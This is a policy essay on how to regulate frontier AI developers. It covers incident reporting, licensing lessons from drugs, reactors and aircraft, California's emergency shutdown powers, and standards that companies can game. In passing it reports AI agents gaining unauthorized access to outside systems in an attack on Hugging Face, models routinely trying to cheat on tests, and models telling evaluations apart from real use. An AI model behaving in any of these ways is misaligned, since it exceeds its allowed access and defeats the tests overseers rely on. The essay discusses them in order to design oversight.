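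For AI, Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on what would teach officials most about the risks, such as unexpected behavior, advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. This goal is sensible but too vague to be the whole legal test, because a developer could always say it had expected the behavior. A clearer trigger would be a frontier model gaining unauthorized access to a computer system outside its developer's control. The July breach would have met this test without anyone having to decide whether the models had been deceptive. A second trigger could be the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

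A broader rule could produce many reports about minor events. METR found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests, so a duty to report every attempt to get around a restriction could make the serious cases hard to find. The law would also have to define what counts as one incident. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a badly written rule might require a separate report for each. Developers could report access to outside systems within days and send periodic summaries of lesser events. If an agency received 2,000 reports a year and spent half a day on each, it would need about five full-time reviewers. That is affordable, but the agency would have to find people with the right expertise.

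More seriously, a duty to report the incidents a developer discovers can discourage it from looking for them. A company with poor monitoring would have fewer incidents to report than a careful one, and might appear safer. Protecting developers that report promptly, as in aviation, would reduce this incentive, but a minimum standard for monitoring would address it more directly.

The second remedy is to cover internal use more fully. SB 53 makes large developers summarize any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use but sets no minimum for how thorough they must be. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty rewards companies for assessing less, or less rigorously. Legislators could require an assessment before a developer gives a new model internet access or lets it work unsupervised for long periods. OpenAI later asked California to cover models during training and evaluation too.

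Developers make many internal versions of a model, and fully assessing each one would slow research, including safety research. The assessments would also give a state agency secrets that rivals and foreign governments would like to steal, and some developers might move the work abroad. Requiring assessments based on what a model can access would exempt most versions. Officials could also inspect the most sensitive material at the company instead of storing copies.

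The third remedy is to let an agency update the thresholds. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general change which developers the law covered, but legislators removed this power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates by January 1, 2027, and every year after. The department has to consider whether a company could tell in advance that the law would cover it, and whether outsiders could check this. Only the legislature can adopt the recommendations. By contrast, the European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

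An agency can change a threshold faster than a legislature can, but that includes weakening it, and companies would have a reason to lobby the agency every year. Frequent changes would also make it hard for a developer to know which rules will apply to a model that takes months to train. A law could limit these problems by letting the agency move the computing threshold only within a set range and with several months' notice. It could also let the agency apply the rules to a model below the threshold if tests show dangerous capabilities. This would help the law cover efficient models like R1, although the agency would first have to learn that such a model existed and get access to test it.

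## Decide whether developers must ask permission first

The American state laws mostly let a developer train and release a model without anyone's approval, as long as it meets its duties to publish and report. Under licensing, the developer would have to wait while officials reviewed the evidence.

### How a license changes the developer's choice

In the earlier liability example, a developer with $20 billion in assets had a model that could cause a $100 billion accident. It would not pay $200 million for intensive testing, because it could not lose more than it owned. Suppose it needs those test results to get a license, and releasing the model would earn it $3 billion. It would then pay for the tests, because without them it would miss out on the $3 billion. A developer with no assets would do the same.

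A license requirement also discourages companies from applying if they expect to be refused. If the tests cost $200 million and an approved product would earn $1 billion, applying is worthwhile only for a company that thinks it has more than a 20% chance of approval. A company that puts its chances at 10% would expect to lose $100 million, so it improves the product or drops it, and the regulator never sees the bad version. An agency that refuses few applications may therefore be doing its job well, or it may be approving everything. The number of projects that companies change or abandon before applying would help show which is happening.

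The same arithmetic can keep good products off the market. A company won't pay for a $200 million test of a safe product that would earn it $150 million. American drug law had this problem with rare diseases, and since 1983 Congress has offered tax credits and seven years of market exclusivity to companies that develop drugs for them.

Licensing matters most when nobody knows whether a product is safe. Some 2025 models might have helped novices build biological weapons. Their developers added extra safeguards, but no American law required them to prove that the safeguards worked. A licensing law would have required that proof before release.

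Drugs, nuclear reactors and aircraft all need a license in the United States, but their regulators differ in what they approve and what evidence they require.

| | Drugs | Reactors | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the license covers | A drug for a stated use | A plant at a particular site, and its operator | A design, with separate approval for production |
| Main evidence | Trials in people | Analysis of how the plant would behave in an accident | Calculations, ground tests and flight tests |
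| Who produces it | The company, under FDA rules | The utility and the reactor's designer | The manufacturer, some of whose staff also check it for the regulator |
| Afterwards | Safety reports, new warnings, withdrawal | Inspectors based at the plant, shutdown orders | Mandatory repairs, grounding |

### Drugs: the price of delay and of haste

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, recounts that in 1937 the S.E. Massengill company checked its new liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The product contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. Selling an untested poison as medicine was not in itself illegal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the label called it an "elixir," which implied that it contained alcohol.

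A law Congress passed in 1938 made companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. But if the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could go ahead, so a drug could reach the market because its reviewer was overworked. In 1960 the FDA assigned Frances Kelsey an application for the sedative thalidomide. Kelsey kept finding it incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The United States had 17 known cases. While waiting for approval, the company had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors as an experiment, and the law did little to control experiments.

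Congress closed both gaps in 1962. A drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had not objected, companies had to show that drugs were effective as well as safe, and the FDA gained authority over trials before they began. Companies now usually test a drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 gives it to perhaps 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose, phase 2 to as many as several hundred patients, and phase 3 to as many as a few thousand. A drug moves to the next phase only if the last one went well. FDA staff then take about 6 to 10 months to review the results.

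The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law. That figure overstates the loss to patients, since some of the missing drugs would not have worked and the decline had already begun. A later reform gives a better measure. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in exchange the agency promised decisions by fixed deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs under this system had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most about 56,000 had been lost to drugs that the FDA approved and later withdrew.

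The deadlines may have done harm, though. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal as other drugs. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8), and FDA staff disputed some of the data. Difficult applications may also take longer to review, which could explain some of the difference. But a follow-up study in 2012 again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline.

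These results are compatible because extra reviewers can speed up every decision, while a deadline mainly speeds up decisions that reviewers are not ready to make. An AI licensing agency would do better to ask for more staff than to promise deadlines it can meet only by approving applications. If it did set deadlines, outsiders could watch for a cluster of approvals just before them.

### Reactors: how much did licensing cost?

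A nuclear regulator can't run trials that risk a meltdown, so the applicant has to show by analysis that the plant would withstand a list of possible accidents. The analysis draws on physics, experiments and component failure rates. After each plant opens, the regulator keeps inspectors there, and the industry's own inspection body also checks it.

Until 1989 an American utility needed one license to build a reactor and another to run it, so it could spend the full cost of construction before it knew whether it could operate the plant. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial service. Its operating license depended on evacuation planning, but local and state officials refused to take part. By the time the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a full license in 1989, the utility had agreed to close the plant. That year the commission also introduced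 a combined license, which settles most questions before construction starts.

People who blame regulation for the price of nuclear power point to reactors that were half built when the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to new requirements. Their owners had to redo finished work while paying interest on the loans, and these reactors generally cost much more than earlier ones.

But utilities had started canceling orders before the accident, as growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that "soft" factors such as the supervision of labor contributed over half of the rise in American construction costs from 1976 to 1987. They attributed the later doubling of the cost of containment buildings only partly to safety rules. Regulation may also have caused some of the extra supervision, so these categories don't cleanly separate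 the effects of regulation from those of bad management. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that costs fell over time in South Korea, though critics have questioned the Korean figures. South Korea also licenses reactors, but it built the same designs repeatedly.

Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia are further evidence that licensing is only part of the problem. They began operating about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. Most of the overrun came after they received combined licenses in 2012. The project's problems included an unfinished design, badly made components and the bankruptcy of the main contractor.

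Licensing probably raised the price of reactors and stopped some from being built, but nobody has established how many. The evidence is clearer that late changes are expensive. The equivalent for AI would be a regulator announcing a new test after a developer has spent a billion dollars on a training run. The safety analysis for a nuclear license also leaves out the harm of not building the reactor, such as the deaths from smoke when a utility can't get approval and burns coal instead.

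### Aircraft: letting the manufacturer check itself

In type certification, an aircraft manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agree on the requirements a new design must meet and how to show that it meets each one. The FAA has far fewer engineers than the companies it regulates, so it authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

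Requiring permission first can fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from one sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Legally, the MAX was a modification of a 1960s design, so the FAA concentrated on what was new. Boeing wanted the list of changes to be short because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

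According to the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and the FAA officials who agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual did not know about the change. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in that role said they had perceived undue pressure.

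The FAA's own decisions also contributed. Its managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their technical staff, according to the committee. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the uncorrected design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash.

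The FAA relied on delegation during decades in which flying became much safer, so the crashes don't prove that delegation is always a mistake. But an agency can only oversee work it knows about. An AI regulator would almost certainly have to let developers run many of their own tests. It should at least decide for itself which changes to a model are significant, because the developer has the most to gain from calling them minor. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve each of the company employees who act on its behalf and made it illegal for their managers to interfere with them.

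### What licensing would look like for AI

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first detailed licensing proposals. Several of its contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The paper suggested that developers might need a license to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. It supported licensing only for the highest-risk work, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules seemed inadequate.

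*Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's process. Before starting a training run above a computing threshold, a developer would have to get authorization by estimating the model's capabilities and showing that its security was adequate. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each. If the results were good enough, the regulator would issue a document setting out how the developer could deploy the model and what it had to monitor.

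China already has something close to a release license. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. The assessments give a lot of weight to political content. They show that a government can review models before release, but not that the review prevents accidents.

The regulation of drugs, reactors and aircraft suggests that licensing works under four conditions. Officials need a definition of the product, tests that predict harm, the ability to refuse an application, and a point at which they can stop the activity. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

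**Officials must be able to define the product they license.** Engineers can design a realistic crash test because they know how people use cars. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that a general-purpose model has no particular task, so regulators have no obvious conditions to test it under. Developers also update models frequently, and the regulator has to decide which updates need a new license. Carpenter and Ezell add in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that many parties shape what an AI system does, which makes it hard to say where the product ends.

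The FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, but each had a stated medical purpose. The agency also lets some manufacturers get a plan for future changes approved in advance. An AI regulator could do something similar by approving a model for a certain range of capabilities and kinds of access. The developer could fix bugs freely, but would need further approval before letting the model control other companies' computers, for example. The regulator should compare each version with the last one it fully reviewed, so that a developer can't avoid review by splitting a large change into many small ones.

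Governments could also license the company instead of the model, as Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed in 2023 for the largest online platforms. This avoids having to define the product, but a well-run company can still build a dangerous model.

**Tests that predict harm.** AI compares worst with drugs and aircraft here. If a bad model has an even chance of passing the test in the earlier example, its developer can expect to make $300 million by applying (half of $1 billion, minus $200 million). A weak test would therefore attract the applications that a license is supposed to deter and give customers false confidence in any model that passed.

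Rare failures are especially hard to find. Suppose an AI agent does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 99% chance of missing it, but if customers give the agent 100 million tasks, they should expect about 100 disasters. Drug trials miss rare side effects for the same reason. A developer can run far more tests than a drug company can recruit patients, but the extra tests help only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The findings of Bengio and colleagues make that doubtful.

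Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that methods for testing dangerous capabilities were immature. Evidence about what models can do has since improved, but a regulator deciding whether to grant a license must also predict what a model will do and whether its safeguards will hold. Carpenter and Ezell say this is difficult partly because of deep uncertainty, meaning that nobody can list the possible harms, let alone give their probabilities.

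A regulator could copy nuclear licensing and ask for a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that developers submit such a "safety case" before a frontier training run. A safety case suits rare disasters better than a trial does. But nuclear engineers can base their arguments on well-understood physics, and AI developers have no equivalent theory of how a model will behave.

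A licensing agency should have a manageable number of applications, because only a few companies train frontier models. But it needs staff who understand the applicants' evidence well enough to reject it, and if it depends on the industry for that expertise, it may end up serving the industry. Guha and colleagues note that the agency must also be able to monitor licensees and revoke licenses.

Regulators can also refuse more easily before a model is trained. By the time a developer asks to release it, the developer may have spent billions of dollars, and its investors and customers will be waiting. Officials who would have rejected the plan may be reluctant to block the finished product. This is a reason to require approval before training as well as before release, and to publish the criteria in advance.

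The federal government doesn't currently want the power to require permission. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary arrangement for developers to share models with federal evaluators, and it states that it can't be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the Hoover Institution. President Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft.

**Requiring permission first gives officials a point at which they can stop the activity.** In 1937 the FDA sent nearly all of its inspectors to collect the poisonous sulfanilamide elixir, and they recovered 234 gallons. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

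Regulators have a better opportunity before training, because a large data center is far easier to find than a copied file. A frontier training run needs a huge number of advanced chips for months, and Belfield suggests letting only developers that accept oversight accumulate them. This would work less well if developers used efficient training methods or smaller clusters in several places.

### California's emergency powers

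California's November 2026 recommendations focus on this last condition. Companies would need verified containment protocols for switching off their models, to support the state's power to order an emergency shutdown. The idea of a "kill switch" goes back to the vetoed SB 1047, as Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

This differs from a license because officials must act to stop a developer. The Governor of California's summary calls for state standards and independent testing, but it does not propose that developers wait for state approval. A developer could continue until officials decided there was an emergency. If they were unsure, the model would keep running, whereas a license would let them leave it switched off.

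A regulator with the power to shut down a model may not use it in time. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash, and had an estimate that supported doing so, but it waited. Officials would hesitate even more before switching off a model that hospitals and banks used every day. They would be more likely to act if they had milder options, such as disconnecting a model from the internet or suspending its use as an agent. The state could also require regular drills in which developers show how long a shutdown takes and which customers lose service.

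An order also depends on someone noticing the emergency. It could have interrupted the July attack on Hugging Face only if OpenAI or another company had detected the attack in time and told the state. An order would not affect copies of the weights outside the developer's control.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called the recommended limit on recursive self-improvement a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The governor's office describes it as a power to impose a cap, which is weaker because developers could continue until the state used that power.

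A cap would cover work that a release license would miss, since a company could improve its models this way for months without selling any of them. But the cap would apply only when a model designs its successor "without human input," so a developer could have one engineer approve each of the model's plans without reading them closely and claim that a human was involved. The state could more easily enforce a limit on something measurable, such as the amount of computing power that AI agents can commit to training new models before a named person reviews the plan. The recommendations also call for transparency about automated AI research, which the state would need in order to know when to impose a cap and whether companies obeyed it.

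### Objections to licensing

**Licensing would protect large companies.** Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, which summarizes work by Guha and colleagues, warns that licensing could burden smaller developers and concentrate the market. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed licensing to the Senate in 2023, and his support did not reassure people with this concern.

The size of the effect depends on what the license covers. If an application cost $50 million, it would add 5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 50% to that of a $100 million one. Belfield argues that almost no company can afford frontier training anyway, so a license for frontier models would add little to the barrier. That argument was more convincing before DeepSeek trained a strong model with relatively little computing power. Governments could subsidize applications from smaller developers, as Anderljung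 and colleagues suggest, but those developers would still have to wait just as long for approval.

**It would delay benefits.** Suppose a review takes three months and the public loses $300 million a month in benefits from the model, or $900 million in total. If the review halves a 1% chance of a $100 billion accident, it saves an expected $500 million, which is less than the delay costs. If the accident would cost $1 trillion, the review saves an expected $5 billion and is clearly worth the delay. But if the review cut the risk of that larger accident only from 1% to 0.9%, it would save $1 billion, barely more than the delay costs. The case for a license therefore depends on both the size of the possible harm and the quality of the tests.

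Licensing could also slow safety research, which often requires access to the most capable models. The regulator could exempt contained experiments on models it had already reviewed, but it would have to check that companies did not label ordinary product development as safety research.

**It is too early.** Guha and colleagues recall fears in 2010 that amateurs would use synthetic biology to make dangerous pathogens, and the disasters did not follow. In 2024 they also doubted that language models added much to what someone planning a biological attack could find on Wikipedia. That doubt is harder to defend now, because a year later developers' own tests could not rule out that their models would give significant help. Their worry about fixing the wrong requirements in law, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues share, is still reasonable. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and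 Rachman (2025) propose a British regulator for the most advanced AI development that would work from broad principles. Principles are easier to update than detailed rules, but they also make it harder for a company to predict whether it will get a license.

**A release license would come too late.** It does nothing about harm during training and testing. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released them, much as thalidomide reached American patients through an experiment. A developer could also use a model internally for years and never apply for a license. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use among the main obstacles to its scheme.

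Other industries have licenses for this stage. Anderljung and colleagues mention experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate and fly under restrictions, and the American program for dangerous pathogens, which requires laboratories to register, assess their security and accept inspections. A similar license for AI would let a developer train or test its most capable models only in a facility that met requirements for containing them and protecting their weights.

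Frontier AI is much closer to meeting the four conditions for this kind of license than for a license to release. The product being licensed is a facility and its controls, which officials can describe. They can test it by hiring experts to try to steal the weights or break out of the test environment. Refusing a license is easier at this stage because the developer hasn't yet paid for the training run and there is no model to recall. The main weakness is that a facility secure against human experts may not contain a more capable model, so the tests would have to get harder as models improved.

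The regulator would need to choose the starting security level carefully. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Companies' security has probably improved since then, but a regulator that immediately demanded protection against foreign governments might have to refuse every applicant. It would come under heavy pressure to make exceptions, and developers would learn that the requirement was negotiable. Raising the required level every year on a set timetable would give developers time to build the defenses and make it more believable that the regulator would eventually refuse permission.

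## Write standards that cannot be met on paper alone

Licenses, audits and reporting duties all need a standard. If a developer can meet that standard just by writing a document, the law may do very little to improve safety.

### Methods, results and plans

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies standards by whether the government regulates a company's planning, its actions or its results. A standard can prescribe a method or a result. It can also require the company to study its own risks and plan how to control them, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation.

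| What the standard prescribes | Example for protecting model weights | When it suits | How a developer could comply without being safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method | Encrypt the weights and have two employees approve any copy | Companies are alike and their technology is stable | Leave open a route that the rule does not mention |
| A result | Hired experts must fail to steal the weights in four weeks | Officials can measure the result cheaply | Prepare only for that kind of attack |
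| A plan | Work out who might steal the weights, write a security plan and follow it | Results are hard to measure, and companies differ or change quickly | Write an undemanding plan |

American meat inspection shows why a government might require companies to write their own safety plans. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely reveals bacteria, and processing plants had become too varied for one set of instructions. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told each plant to find the points where it could control contamination, set a limit for each and keep records. Inspectors can read the records and take their own samples, and a plant that ships contaminated meat breaks the rules even if its records are in order.

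Massachusetts chose a weaker version for toxic chemicals. Companies there must write a plan to use less of these chemicals, but they don't have to follow it, and the public cannot read it.

Requiring only planning can still help if companies have overlooked something. Suppose a $5 million study has a 10% chance of finding a safer method that would also save the developer $20 million. The expected saving is only $2 million, so the developer won't pay for the study unless the law requires it. If the study finds such a method, the developer will adopt it willingly. But if the safer method would instead cost $20 million, the developer will probably ignore it unless the law also requires action. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that management-based strategies can help but are not reliable enough to be the main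 form of environmental protection.

Frontier AI mostly meets the conditions for requiring plans. Nobody can directly measure a small chance of catastrophe, and although the few frontier developers work in similar ways, their methods change within months. Lawmakers can still use other kinds of standards for the parts of developers' work that are easier to regulate. A law could prescribe encryption and access controls, which are established practices, and officials can easily check whether an incident report arrived within 72 hours.

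### Banks that measured their own risk

A standard can depend on a number that the regulated company calculates. Banks have done this since 2007, and the results are discouraging.

Banks fund their loans partly with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Regulators require a minimum because the owners don't bear all the harm if the bank fails. The first international agreement on these minimums, Basel I, put loans into broad categories with a fixed requirement for each. Banks could therefore make the riskiest loans in a category, and earn more interest, without needing more capital. The next agreement, Basel II, let banks estimate each borrower's chance of default with their own models. The higher the estimate, the more capital the bank needed.

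*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) checked these estimates using German data. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 large ones applied to use their own models. Supervisors had to approve each model, so the banks moved their loans to the new system in stages. In the meantime, a bank's estimates determined how much capital it had to hold for some loans, while for others it reported estimates that did not affect its capital. A company might have one loan of each kind, from two banks, and both banks had to estimate the company's chance of defaulting within a year.

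For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement. At the median estimate, that reduced the capital a bank needed by 12.5% to 17.5%. Losses and interest rates on these loans were similar or higher, so the banks apparently knew about the risk and were charging for it. If they had used actual default rates instead of their own estimates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

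Banks that were short of capital, and so had more to gain, reported lower estimates than other banks for the same company, which makes innocent error less likely. But Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Estimates for existing loans didn't drop when banks moved them to the new system, and the problem was worse for loans made after the reform than for loans made just before it. The models seem to have become less accurate because capital now depended on them. For example, a loan officer might have left out doubts about a company's managers that no supervisor could verify.

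Supervisors had approved these models. A bank had to use a model internally for at least three years before approval and check it every year afterward. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, too many for supervisors to examine closely.

AI developers have at least as much discretion. They choose which tests to run, how hard to try to bring out a dangerous ability and what score should worry them. If a high score would trigger expensive safeguards, a developer has a reason to stop testing early, and each decision may look reasonable on its own. The interest rates suggest one way to notice this. Officials should ask for an explanation if a developer tells customers its model is an excellent virologist but tells the regulator the model offers little help with biology.

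The later review *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025) favors simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, regardless of how safe the bank thinks those assets are. An AI law could similarly require a minimum level of security for every model above a computing threshold, whatever the developer's own tests showed. Such a minimum treats safe and dangerous models alike, which is the fault Basel II tried to correct. It would therefore work best alongside further requirements based on developers' own assessments.

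### Cars that recognized the test

Regulators can avoid some of this by specifying the test themselves, but then companies may design their products for the test. American emissions tests took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published sequence of speeds. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted diesel cars with portable instruments and drove the cars on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens, a Jetta and a Passat, emitted 15 to 35 times and 5 to 20 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, respectively. These gases irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Both cars had met the limit in the laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the standard was achievable.

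Volkswagen had installed software that recognized the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems, then admitted the truth in September 2015, after California's regulators kept testing the cars and officials threatened not to approve the next year's models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

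Other manufacturers' cars also polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the West Virginia study, reported that modern diesel cars emitted on average about seven times the EU limit on the road. Some manufacturers, for example, reduced pollution controls in cold weather and said this protected the engine. In 2017 the EU started requiring new car models to pass a test on public roads as well, although at first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

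A standard based on a fixed AI test would have the same weakness, because a developer could train its model on similar questions. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the test, but Bengio and colleagues found that AI models can increasingly tell tests from real use, and nobody has to program them to do so. A rule against deliberate cheating would therefore be too narrow. Regulators could vary the tests, keep some of them secret and compare the results with records of how the model behaves for customers, which is the nearest equivalent to testing a car on the road.

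### What the European code requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed standard for frontier developers. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and advocacy groups. The chairs were the AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the 2023 licensing proposal, was one of six vice-chairs.

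The code mostly requires plans. Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify the severe risks it might pose, test for them, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, the signatory must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. It must also give the European Commission's AI Office a framework describing its general approach and a report on its findings for each model.

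Signatories decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but they have to justify the decision. For the main risks, they must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allow a safety margin. They must also forecast when one of their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The weakest part is the risk estimate, which can be a single word such as "moderate" that two developers could use for very different dangers.

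Some of the code's requirements are hard to satisfy with a well-written document alone. Each model report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test, and the AI Office can request more. Signatories usually have to give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Signatories must review at least once a year whether they have followed their own frameworks and record any lapses.

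Each signatory to the code must also say who in the company is responsible for risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the signatory must assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership of the risk, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company could do that just by adding titles to an organization chart, but the code also requires it to give these people adequate staff, money, information and computing power. Officials would learn more by asking how much computing power the safety team requested and received than by looking at the chart.

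The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list. Signatories can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Other companies must also comply with the act, but have to show it another way. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, and the AI Office can still penalize a signatory that breaks the act.

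### What smaller developers wrote

The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties under the AI Act, mainly to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) looked for signs of a response to the Act on Hugging Face, where developers describe what they share on pages called cards. They searched more than 4.2 million cards describing models, datasets and applications, about a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers.

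Only 1,394 cards, or about one in 3,000, mentioned the act in a relevant way. Two researchers read and classified them all. In 1,128 of these (81%), the mention was a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically no longer than a paragraph. Some owners simply declared that they complied, while others told users in the EU that the act applied to them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that these statements were more about who was responsible than how anyone complied.

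The study counts mentions, so it can't show how many developers broke the law. A card could contain everything the act requires without mentioning the act, and the act imposes few or no duties for many items on the site. Most of the items' owners are also very different from frontier developers, which have legal departments and receive letters from the AI Office. The finding is more useful as a warning about how standards are worded. If a standard lets a company write only "we comply", many will do so. A template could instead require the developer to state which test it ran, on which version and with what result.

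### Promises that companies can rewrite

California's SB 53 leaves more to developers than the European code does. A large developer sets the thresholds in its own safety framework, and the state doesn't have to approve them. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the emergency office's page on the law, a large developer must also send a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, but it can choose "another reasonable schedule" instead of reporting every three months. Still, SB 53 is stronger than the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals because the safety frameworks are public and developers have to follow them.

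Making promises binding can also lead companies to promise less. A developer that pledges to stop training under certain conditions may break the law if it carries on, so it has a reason to pledge only to "consider appropriate measures", which allows almost anything. Developers can also change promises that become inconvenient, as several had done before SB 53 took effect.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under the framework and said it would handle persuasion through other policies. The following month, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply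 to that model. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with advanced access to Anthropic's systems.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. It argued that stopping on its own would not help if less careful rivals continued. SB 53 was already in force, but it lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes and justifies the change. Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. So a company may do more than its framework requires, but the public can't count on it.

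OpenAI's clause resembles the race model's conditionally safe strategy, in which a developer copies its rival's last move. Both companies' reasoning supports a minimum standard for everyone, because a developer would have less reason to relax its own safeguards if its rivals had to keep theirs. The minimum standards due under the White House accord can't reliably hold rivals to their safeguards, because the accord is voluntary.

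Some loosening of a framework is sensible, such as dropping a test that is no longer informative. A law that banned all loosening would also make developers even more reluctant to promise much. A better rule might apply a weaker framework only to models whose training began after the developer published it. The developer could then correct its mistakes, but it could not relax a threshold because a finished model had just crossed it.

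### The case for flexible standards

The main argument for letting developers write their own frameworks is that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The tasks have grown much longer since. A rule from early 2025 that required tests on ten-minute tasks would have become nearly useless within a year, but developers would still have had to run the tests.

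Developers also know more than officials about which safeguards work. Requiring a specific safeguard can discourage them from looking for a better one, since they would still have to pay for the required one. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers are more likely to consider a rule reasonable, and follow it, if their own company wrote it. Bommasani and colleagues accept much of this reasoning but want independent checks of companies' claims, an approach they call "trust but verify".

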